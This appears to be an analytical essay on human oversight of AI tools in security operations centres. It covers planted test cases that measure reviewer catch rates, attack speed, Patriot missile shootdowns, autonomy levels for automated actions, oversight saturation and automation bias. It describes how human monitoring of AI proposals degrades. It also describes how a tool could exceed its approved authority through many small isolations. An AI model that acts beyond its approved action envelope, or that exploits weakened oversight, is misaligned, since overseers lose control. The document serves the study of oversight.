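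A tool's objective plays the same role as the subordinate's preferences, even though a tool has no career or private perks. If a retailer's tool scores well by stopping intrusions regardless of the disruption, α may be high on most days and low during the holiday sales, when an outage costs the most. In the model, subordinates also look harder for good projects when their boss seldom overrules them, which is a reason to leave them alone. This reason matters much less with software, because its effort normally does not depend on how often an analyst rejects its proposals.

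Aghion and Tirole take α as given, but an SOC has to estimate it from experience. Analysts who have stopped checking get little new evidence about α, and a vendor's update can change it suddenly. Deferring to the tool therefore stays rational only while somebody keeps testing the estimate.

The model also suggests a safeguard that takes less work than full review. If one of the possible projects would do real damage and the subordinate can supply easily verified evidence, the superior can withhold approval until that evidence rules the project out. For example, an SOC could refuse to let a tool wipe a machine until the tool produces proof of a working backup. The analyst would then check one fact instead of reconstructing the whole incident.

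Discrimination equals E for a reviewer who properly examines a share E of all proposals, judges those correctly, and approves the rest unread, because that reviewer rejects a share E of the bad proposals and none of the good ones. By this measure, Anthropic's testers behaved like a superior with an E of about 0.11. Under such a superior, a tool with an e of 0.9 would in effect make 80% of the decisions. The comparison is rough, because real reviewers may glance at every proposal and examine none properly.

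Aghion and Tirole point out that how often a superior overrules a subordinate is a poor measure of the superior's real authority, because a subordinate who expects a refusal does not make the proposal. The same can happen with a tool that engineers have trained on past rejections. It stops proposing what the analysts used to refuse, and the approval rate approaches 100% because human judgement has shaped the tool.

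### Planted test cases

An SOC rarely knows which of its tool's proposals were bad, so it can't calculate discrimination from its ordinary records. It can, however, plant bad proposals and count how many the analysts reject. Ghanem recommends this catch rate as a sign of whether human oversight works. Airports have long done the same with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image.

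*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score. But they caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones. A catch rate from planted cases is thus good for ranking reviewers or following a trend, but it overestimates how many real threats they would stop.

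One possible reason is that planted images sometimes look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 of them to 83 screeners. In about one image in six, the threat was at an odd angle to everything around it. This made it easier to spot, but raised the overall catch rate by only about one percentage point. Many of the bags were also simple, which mattered much more. The catch rate fell by about ten points when the researchers left out the simple bags, and a real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered one. An SOC that plants its bad proposals in simple incidents would likewise overestimate how many its reviewers catch.

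Planted errors can also differ from the errors the tool actually makes. For automated checks, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses the machine's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted. The ratio works for human reviewers too. An analyst who misses 10% of planted errors and 30% of the tool's real ones has a ratio of 3, so the planted test greatly overstates how well that analyst catches real errors. Planting errors adapted from the same tool's past mistakes should bring the two rates closer together.

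Planting bad proposals also changes the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear, and airports use planted threats partly to keep screeners alert. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 3% of bags contained a planted threat. Keeping reviewers alert is a good reason to plant bad proposals permanently, but the results then come from reviewers who expect them and are weak evidence of how a team without such tests would perform.

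The airport system recorded only aggregate counts of other rejected bags, many of them rejected for routine violations such as too much liquid, so it has a catch rate but no false-alarm rate. An SOC can estimate its analysts' false-alarm rates if bad proposals are rare, because the share of ordinary proposals an analyst rejects is then close to the share of good ones rejected. Subtracting this estimate from the first invented reviewer's catch rate gives 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77, against a true value of 0.79. A planted proposal must never run, even if the analyst approves it. Anthropic changed only the text its testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

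A convincing test takes many planted cases. If an analyst catches 60 out of 60, the true miss rate could still be about 5%, since someone who misses 5% has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). With n planted cases and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough ranking, but a ranking reliable enough to decide who needs retraining took 200 or more.

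An analyst who reviews 100 proposals a day, three of them planted, sees 60 planted proposals in 20 working days and 300 in 100 days, by which time the tool may have changed. A team of ten reaches 300 in ten days by pooling its results. But a pooled catch rate of 90% could mean that nine analysts catch every planted proposal and the tenth approves everything.

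## How speed takes decisions away from people

Even a reviewer who spots every bad proposal can't help if the attack is over before the review is finished. Whether this happens depends on how much time the attack leaves and how much the reviewer needs.

### The time available and the time people need

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, the time between an intruder's first entry and the move to a second machine. In criminal intrusions in 2025, breakout time averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes (SecurityBrief US, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, 2026).

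Some criminals only break into networks, then hand their access to a second group that installs ransomware or does other damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, puts the median time to this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the 22 seconds does not measure how long it takes to damage a network. These hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Still, Kutscher advises security teams to treat a routine malware alert as a warning that a worse intrusion is about to follow.

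Mandiant also estimates that the mean time to exploit a software flaw fell to −7 days, meaning that attackers started using a flaw, on average, a week before its patch came out. A few extreme cases can produce a mean like that. If attackers first used nine flaws three days after their patches came out and a tenth flaw 97 days before its patch, the mean would also be −7. But when attackers do use a flaw before a patch exists, approving patches faster doesn't help.

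Many attacks are much slower. The median intruder in Mandiant's investigations went unnoticed for 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases. If a spy has been in a network for four months, the team probably loses little by taking an extra day to decide how to remove them. The pressure for speed comes mostly from ransomware and similar crime.

The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about half a minute to judge a well-explained request, which fits easily into 29 minutes. It takes much longer to understand a situation that nobody has explained. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Within 13 seconds, the cooling pumps stopped, the reactor shut down and several automatic safeguards started. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two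 hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

Suppose an alert about a stolen account waits ten minutes in a queue, and an analyst then needs 25 minutes to work out what the account has accessed. An intruder of average speed would have reached a second machine six minutes before the analyst finished. The company could shorten the queue by hiring more analysts, but no analyst can finish that investigation in 27 seconds.

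### Drexler's reply

Drexler expects competition to push fast decisions to machines wherever AI systems decide better and faster, as in missile guidance and financial trading. But he thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, because more is at stake, there is less urgency, and it is often unclear what would count as a good result.

He then argues that a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its reasoning without giving up the choice. The system doesn't need a complete account of what people value, because it can discard options that are worse than some alternative in every respect and leave people to weigh the costs, benefits and risks of the rest.

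Human choice also doesn't have to slow the response, since a strategy can provide for fast actions in advance. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which allows for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. If events force a change of strategy, a leader can look over the available options and make a "quick, gut choice". Approved strategies can also leave room for extraordinary circumstances. Drexler expects few surprises that require rethinking at superhuman speed, especially among leaders who have had superb advice. He concludes that senior people will keep their authority, because handing over increasingly high-level decisions brings more risk and less benefit unless they are very confident that the AI will choose as they would.

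Choosing by gut gives a leader less control than it seems to. If every option is excellent, a random pick would do nearly as well. If one option is bad, the leader has no time to find out which. A quick choice can still express a leader's priorities when the facts are clear, for example when an executive already knows that she would rather close the online shop for a day than lose the customer data.

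The conclusion is about formal authority, which senior people may well keep. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with full formal authority has little real authority if she rarely has time to investigate.

### When fast actions settle a strategic question

Drexler's division of labour also assumes that tactical actions have only tactical effects. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the US regulators' first account, which others have since disputed, an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and its sales interacted with high-speed trading programs to drive prices down. Each trade was a small tactical action, and nobody had decided to crash the market.

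Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when a price falls too quickly so that people have time to think. On one day in August 2015, they halted trading more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that war has no outside authority that can call a halt. A company under attack can halt its own tools to give its staff time to think, but it can't halt the intruder.

Defensive tools could produce the same kind of result. A retailer's tool might isolate infected servers one at a time until the shop is closed, even though closing it was never a proposed action. The problem grows if many companies use the same tool. In writing about weapons, Scharre argues that identical machines may all make the same mistake at once, whereas people in the same situation make different mistakes.

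The time available for a strategic decision can also be very short. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Doctrine required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He judged that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction instead. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

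The case supports Drexler in one way, because Petrov made a good judgement on a critical matter within minutes. But it undermines Drexler's claim that a strategy approved in advance can cover fast events, because Petrov had to depart from the approved procedure. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

### The Patriot shootdowns

A rule approved in advance is a human decision in the sense that somebody could have chosen differently, but a rule such as "shoot down any missile that attacks the radar" only fixes the response. A person or a machine still has to decide whether the object on the screen is such a missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system twice relied on the system's identification and shot down friendly aircraft.

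On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

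The British inquiry mostly blamed decisions that people had made, or failed to make, before that minute began. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although planners knew which threats to expect from Iraq. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace. The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

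Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But if it had been a real missile, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew.

Accounts of the engagement mode differ. Scharre describes the battery as semi-autonomous, meaning an operator had to approve the shot and did. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic". If Scharre is right, the machine's classification determined the outcome even though the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had to approve the shot.

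After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at any target the system has identified, so the officer had in effect given the order to fire without realising it. One launcher fired a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley thinks the missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked onto the jet, though Scharre treats this only as a possibility. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch, which Hawley thought undeserved.

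Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft. In Iraq, the Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, making nearly a third of its alarms false. Firing without waiting for approval may have been a good rule for Safeguard, but the people who chose it were planning for a nuclear attack rather than a sky crowded with friendly aircraft.

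The speed also had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. Hawley himself accepts that such engagements leave too little time for a person to control each step, and that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who tried. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. By Hawley's account, getting approval often takes too long to stop ballistic missiles, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Senior people kept their authority, as Drexler predicts, but gave up much of the system's speed to do so.

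Later the Army added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but learning from mistakes took longer than firing. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release its investigation of the F/A-18 case. As of 2017, Hawley still considered training too short, and similar mistakes still happened in tests.

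### A contest with no one in the loop

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 is the best case for letting machines run alone. Seven teams' systems worked on real open-source software for about 143 hours and together patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). That is 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found, although DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and Ghanem both give 68% as the share of found flaws that the systems patched. DARPA also reports that the teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes.

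People directed these systems through the scoring rules. A successful patch earned three to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned one or two. A last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. The penalty for mistakes was small, and a system that was wrong half the time lost about 6% of its points on a task. A small penalty is sensible in a contest, where it encourages attempts, but it would be reckless in a tool that patches a hospital's live records system. After the semifinal, the organisers corrected their rules by dropping a requirement that had penalised systems good at patching but poor at finding flaws.

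So people can direct machines effectively without approving anything for six days. This was safe in the contest because no live service depended on the patches, so a bad one harmed nobody, and because the judges could test each patch against every team's attacks on the same flaw. The Patriot crews, by contrast, couldn't undo a launch, and they had no good independent check on the computer's classification because one identification system was faulty and the other was missing its codes. For the 18 real flaws that the contest systems found, the teams had to go through the people who maintain the software.

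### Ghanem's levels of autonomy

Ghanem calls the set of fast, reversible actions that an accountable person approves in advance an "action envelope". Anything outside the envelope waits for approval. If it can't wait, the machine may not do it at all. His framework has five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the machine and the person do |
|---|---|
| 0. Manual | The person acts, perhaps with information from the machine |
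| 1. Advisory | The machine proposes; the person decides and acts |
| 2. Approved | The machine prepares an action and carries it out once the person approves |
| 3. Bounded | The machine acts within its envelope; the person can stop it and checks a sample afterwards |
| 4. Full | The machine acts; people find out afterwards or not at all |

Five properties of an action determine the highest level it may have: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. An action is verifiable if there is an independent check on it that doesn't tend to fail in the same cases as the machine. It is adversarially exposed if an attacker can shape the machine's input, or if the action changes the machine's own training or safeguards.

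Level 4 requires low consequence, fast automatic reversal, strong verification and low exposure. An action can be level 3 if it fails only one of these conditions, or if it leaves too little time for review but is easy to reverse or verify. Level 2 is for serious or irreversible actions when there is time for an informed decision. Level 1 applies when verification is weak and either the consequence or the exposure is high.

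An office worker's laptop might start contacting a known criminal server at three in the morning. If the tool isolates it by mistake, the worker loses part of a morning, and a technician can reconnect it in minutes if the company has tested how. Breakout time averages 29 minutes, so there may be no time to investigate. Isolating the laptop is therefore a level 3 action, which the tool takes immediately and a person reviews later.

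The classification is less clear if nothing independent confirms the infection. An intruder who learns what triggers isolation could provoke it on healthy machines, so weak verification and high exposure would also put the laptop at level 1. Ghanem doesn't say which of the two rules takes precedence. Here, a simple check of the server's address against a fixed list would resolve the conflict in favour of level 3.

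Suppose that ransomware is spreading through a hospital and the tool could shut down the whole network. That would cut staff off from records and test results. Engineers can reconnect the network later, but the harm from delayed treatment may be permanent. Verification is also difficult, because someone has to judge whether a shutdown would do less harm than the ransomware. This rules out levels 3 and 4, and level 2 requires time that the hospital may not have, so the tool is only allowed to warn and advise. If the person in charge then takes 40 minutes to decide, the ransomware may have disabled the network anyway, so forbidding the tool to act is not necessarily safer.

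Ghanem sets aside systems that control physical equipment for separate treatment, because their actions are often impossible to undo. A hospital network that runs infusion pumps and scanners partly fits this description.

Before any attack, the hospital can separate the wards' systems from the office network, so that a tool can cut the link between them in seconds while the wards keep working. It can store backups where intruders can't alter them, which matters more now that ransomware groups deliberately destroy backups, as Kutscher reports. It can also keep someone on call who has the authority to order a full shutdown and has rehearsed it. These are slow strategic choices of the kind Drexler wants people to make, and they increase the number of fast actions that a machine can safely take.

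The hospital also needs a limit on the total number of isolations. A tool with level 3 authority over single laptops could isolate all 400 of them and close the offices without anyone approving the closure. Suppose the limit is 20 an hour, after which a person must approve each case. Fast ransomware could infect a hundred machines while the tool waits, and a clever intruder could use up the limit with false alarms first. A higher limit reduces both problems but lets the tool do more damage when it is wrong. Ghanem reserves any change to the envelope for people, so the tool can't raise the limit itself. But a person deciding whether to raise it during an attack may have as little time to think as the Patriot crew did.

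## How alert volume takes decisions away from people

Few alerts need an answer within 27 seconds, so an analyst usually has time to investigate any one of them. But analysts can't investigate them all, so something has to determine which ones they never open.

### How many alerts go uninvestigated

In March 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published Fuchs's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026). The paper draws mostly on other people's research, and its sponsor, according to the SANS Institute's summary, is TandemTrace, whose AI platform the paper uses as its example. Fuchs writes that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Fuchs credits the last two figures to the 2025 SANS survey, but Crowley's report of that survey, *SANS SOC Survey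 2025* (2025), contains neither. The next edition, Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), covers 444 people who work in security operations and a separate group of 69 executives, but doesn't give the number of alerts they receive or leave uninvestigated.

The other available numbers come from companies that sell AI tools for handling alerts. The 1,450 people Vectra AI surveyed reported an average of 2,992 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed (TechIntelPro, *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap*, 2026). A study sponsored by Crogl put the average at 4,330 alerts a day for a staff of seven, who investigated 37% (TechSpective, *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day*, 2026). In a survey of 250 people for Prophet Security, the average organisation left 28% uninvestigated (Kohgadai, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 2026).

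These figures are people's estimates of their own workplaces, and the surveys' sponsors benefit if the problem looks large. The averages are also misleading. The Prophet Security survey's mean was close to 1,000 alerts a day, but its median was only about 100, because a few very large organisations pull the mean up. Vectra's average was 3,832 a year earlier, so the load isn't rising everywhere. I would trust only what the surveys agree on, which is that teams leave between a quarter and two-thirds of their alerts unexamined.

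In many SOCs, most alerts are false alarms. Analysts who have seen hundreds of them tend to pay less attention to the next alert, an effect known as alert fatigue. In Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% the year before. The share who encountered them more than 80% of the time rose from 13% to 20%.

Some teams cope by switching off the rules that raise the alerts. Kohgadai reports that 40% had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. Counts of uninvestigated alerts leave out the ones a disabled rule would have raised. Teams also write exceptions to suppress false positives, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these accumulate in collections of detection rules and tend to stay there. An exception that somebody added in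 a busy week may hide alerts for years, much like the ransomware setting whose creators had left the company.

### What a team can check in a day

Suppose an SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day and keeps three analysts on duty around the clock. Together they work 72 hours a day, or 4,320 minutes, which leaves 1.4 minutes per alert. That staffing is generous compared with Crowley's typical SOC in 2025, whose ten full-time staff, on a 40-hour week, would supply about 57 hours a day even if they only read alerts.

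If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the team can check 288 alerts, or 9.6% of them. Fifteen minutes is optimistic, since respondents to Kohgadai's survey put the median investigation at about 45 minutes.

If a filter passes on 5% of the alerts, the analysts receive 150 a day and have 29 minutes for each, which is enough to do the job well. The filter decides the other 2,850 alone. If the 3,000 daily alerts include three real attacks and the filter misses 10% of attacks, it dismisses about one attack every three days, or 110 a year, without anybody seeing it.

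Without the filter, a team that picked 288 alerts at random would miss an average of 2.7 of the three attacks each day, nine times as many as the filter does. Real teams start with the alerts marked severe, so the people and software that assign the severity labels decide what the analysts will see. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes a vendor's analysis of 25 million alerts, in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had begun as low-severity or informational alerts. Most organisations that install an AI filter are therefore replacing a cruder one. They may well catch more attacks as a result, and they lose little control over the unread alerts because they had little to begin with.

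The 10% figure is invented. Some of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested sent people a larger share of alerts, and others a smaller one. The best design sent them 18.4% of all alerts, which in this SOC would be 552 a day, with less than eight minutes for each. A filter that misses fewer attacks can therefore leave people too little time to judge the alerts it sends them.

A filter can also miss an alert without missing the attack, because an intruder usually sets off several alerts. If a filter had an independent 10% chance of dismissing each of five alerts, it would dismiss all five in one attack out of 100,000. But the chances are rarely independent. A filter that mistakes an intruder for the company's own scanner will probably make the same mistake with the next four alerts, which would bring the chance of missing the whole attack close to 10%.

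### Why people miss rare attacks

An analyst with plenty of time can still miss an attack because attacks are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. When targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%, the share the volunteers missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

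There are at least two explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who almost always answer "nothing here" get quicker at giving that answer, and sometimes give it before they have finished looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a bias in the motor response, and some experimenters have found that people catch such mistakes if they get a chance to correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. A "go back" button would help an analyst who clicked too soon, but probably not one whose attention had wandered.

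How often people miss a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). An analyst who sees phishing every day may still overlook a kind of attack that comes once a year.

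Professional screeners also do worse when threats are rare. In a later study by Wolfe and colleagues, newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners did better. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they stayed sharper in the fifth set, when threats were rare again.

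Reading alerts is more like reading email than looking at X-rays. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 per person), and each attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, meaning that each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. A drop from 2% to 1% would therefore lower accuracy about as much as a drop from 20% to 10%.

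As automation stops more attacks, the ones that get through become rarer, and people become more likely to miss them. Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox. They also consider that someone could cause it deliberately, attacking the human operator's attention instead of the software.

Their participants were not SOC analysts. I know of no equally clean test on working analysts, and *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for running such experiments, noted that researchers had published few quantitative studies of this kind. Still, the effect has appeared in airport screeners and radiologists, who are trained and have strong reasons to care, so I would be surprised if analysts were immune.

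The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower answers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. An SOC therefore shouldn't assume that planting bad proposals keeps its reviewers alert.

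### Oversight saturation

AI agents add their own requests for approval to the alerts that people already have to review. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which there is more agent activity than reviewers can attend to. Reviewers then trust the output too readily or approve requests by reflex. They may eventually disengage and lose the skills they need to judge the work.

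Suppose five agents in an SOC each ask for 20 approvals a day, and a proper review takes four minutes. One person can review all the requests in under seven hours. With ten agents, the reviews would take more than 13 hours. The load may grow faster than the number of agents if they also pass work to one another, since five agents form ten possible pairs and ten agents form 45. A reviewer who wants to know why the last agent in a chain proposed something may first have to read what several others did.

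Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can set in long before any failure. As long as the proposals are good, a reviewer who has stopped reading produces the same results as one who reads everything. If one proposal in 10,000 is bad and the team handles 200 a day, a bad one arrives about every 50 days, so a reviewer could stop reading and keep a clean record for weeks. Meanwhile, the queue gets shorter and approvals per hour go up, which a manager might easily mistake for an improvement.

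The usual SOC statistics wouldn't reveal the problem even after an attack got through. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled was the most commonly reported measure for the tenth year running, and points out that it doesn't measure whether the team caught the right threats. A team that misses more attacks may report fewer incidents.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer, lower for riskier decisions, and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how many planted errors reviewers catch. When the load goes over the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This is good advice for an agent that processes invoices, but it is harder to follow in an SOC, where the intruder sets the pace and may want the defensive agents paused.

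They also suggest measuring the damage directly. The organisation would have people judge past cases with enough time and resources, then compare those judgements with what reviewers catch at their normal load. If reviewers catch 90% of bad proposals when they have enough time and resources but 50% at their normal load, saturation accounts for most of the misses. The nearest thing to an existing measurement is the decline Anthropic saw in its testers over a long session.

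### Whether filtering restores attention

One proposed solution is to filter alerts before they reach analysts. Mike Nichols of the security company Elastic compares today's analysts to detectives who spend all day writing traffic tickets. In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), he describes a goal he calls Alert Zero, where AI agents investigate the alerts and pass only validated attacks to a person.

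The arithmetic supports him in two ways. The analysts in the example get 29 minutes per alert instead of 1.4. Attacks also make up a larger share of their queue, rising from 0.1% (3 in 3,000 alerts) to 1.8% (an average of 2.7 in 150). The prevalence paradox applies to automation that removes attacks and leaves the harmless material behind. A filter that removes harmless alerts makes attacks more common in the queue, so by Sawyer and Hancock's curve people should get better at spotting them.

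Analysts can also spend the time saved on threat hunting, in which they look for intruders without waiting for an alert. In Kohgadai's survey, 38% said a hunt had found malicious activity their detection tools had missed. Freeing time for hunting is probably the best argument for filtering, because a hunter chooses where to look and can find attacks that the filter dismissed. But the argument depends on the organisation spending the hours that way. If it instead adds new sensors until it gets 6,000 alerts a day, the same filter passes on 300, and the time analysts have for each alert falls to 14 minutes.

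But filtering leaves the rare cases among the dismissed alerts, where people are even less likely to find them. About one in 9,500 dismissed alerts is a missed attack. If the team reviews a random 100 of the 2,850 dismissed each day, at 15 minutes apiece, the work takes 25 hours, more than a third of the team's time. It turns up a missed attack about once every 95 days, if the analyst recognises it. Kohgadai reports that 57% of teams using AI require a person to review every verdict before closing the alert. An organisation with 100 alerts a day may manage that properly, but one with 3,000 would again have only 1.4 minutes for each.

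Planting attacks takes less work as a way to find out what the filter misses. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for injecting synthetic attacks into an SOC and scoring the analysts' reports, and a trial that compares two set-ups that differ only in how many false alerts the analysts see. The trial's hypothesis was that fewer false alerts would help analysts identify attacks but would not affect how well they then investigated them. The same comparison would test Nichols's claim if the synthetic attacks enter before the filter. If the team puts them straight into the analysts' queue, it will learn how good the analysts are but nothing about the 2,850 alerts they never see.

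Someone also has to keep checking where the filter draws the line. The length of the queue can't show whether the line is in the right place, because the queue shrinks both when the filter gets better at recognising harmless alerts and when it just dismisses more. To check, a team could pass on 10% of alerts for a week. Its analysts would have 14 minutes for each, which is tight but possible. If half of the missed attacks sit just below the old line, the extra alerts should contain about one missed attack, which would give the team a good reason to move the line.

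## How a machine's verdict changes the reviewer's judgement

Alerts that get through the filter often reach the analyst with a verdict, such as "not malicious", and a short explanation. If the verdict makes the analyst less likely to notice the tool's mistakes, a team with a short queue and plenty of time can still approve whatever the tool proposes.

### Automation bias, fatigue and justified trust

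Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by isolating a healthy server that the tool flagged as infected. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the aid. They missed events it did not flag, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the research, and Ghanem draws on their conclusion that the bias affects experts as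 well as novices and resists training. Vigilance recovered when the automation's reliability varied.

Automation bias makes an analyst more likely to accept the tool's verdict, even when it is wrong. A biased analyst therefore misses more of the attacks that the tool labelled harmless, but may miss fewer of those it labelled malicious. Fatigue, by contrast, makes an analyst miss more attacks regardless of the tool's verdict. Researchers can separate the two effects by giving the same cases to comparable analysts with and without the verdict.

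Justified trust is hard to distinguish from bias because both lead analysts to accept some of a tool's mistakes. An analyst who knows that a tool is right 99% of the time should want strong evidence before overruling it, and so will sometimes accept a wrong verdict. Deference is a bias only when it exceeds what the tool's accuracy and the consequences of mistakes justify. Judging this requires knowing how many errors the analyst avoided by following the tool, as well as how many they made by following it.

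### How often people follow wrong advice

Some recent experiments found fairly little automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice improved pathologists' overall performance, and automation bias "in its purest form" occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Pathologists were often reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right.

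*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for the public, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But the experiment measured only errors of commission. People in both studies also had their own answer before the advice could change it, unlike an analyst who opens an alert and sees the verdict at the top.

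The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens also make disagreeing harder, because it requires a written explanation while agreeing takes one click.

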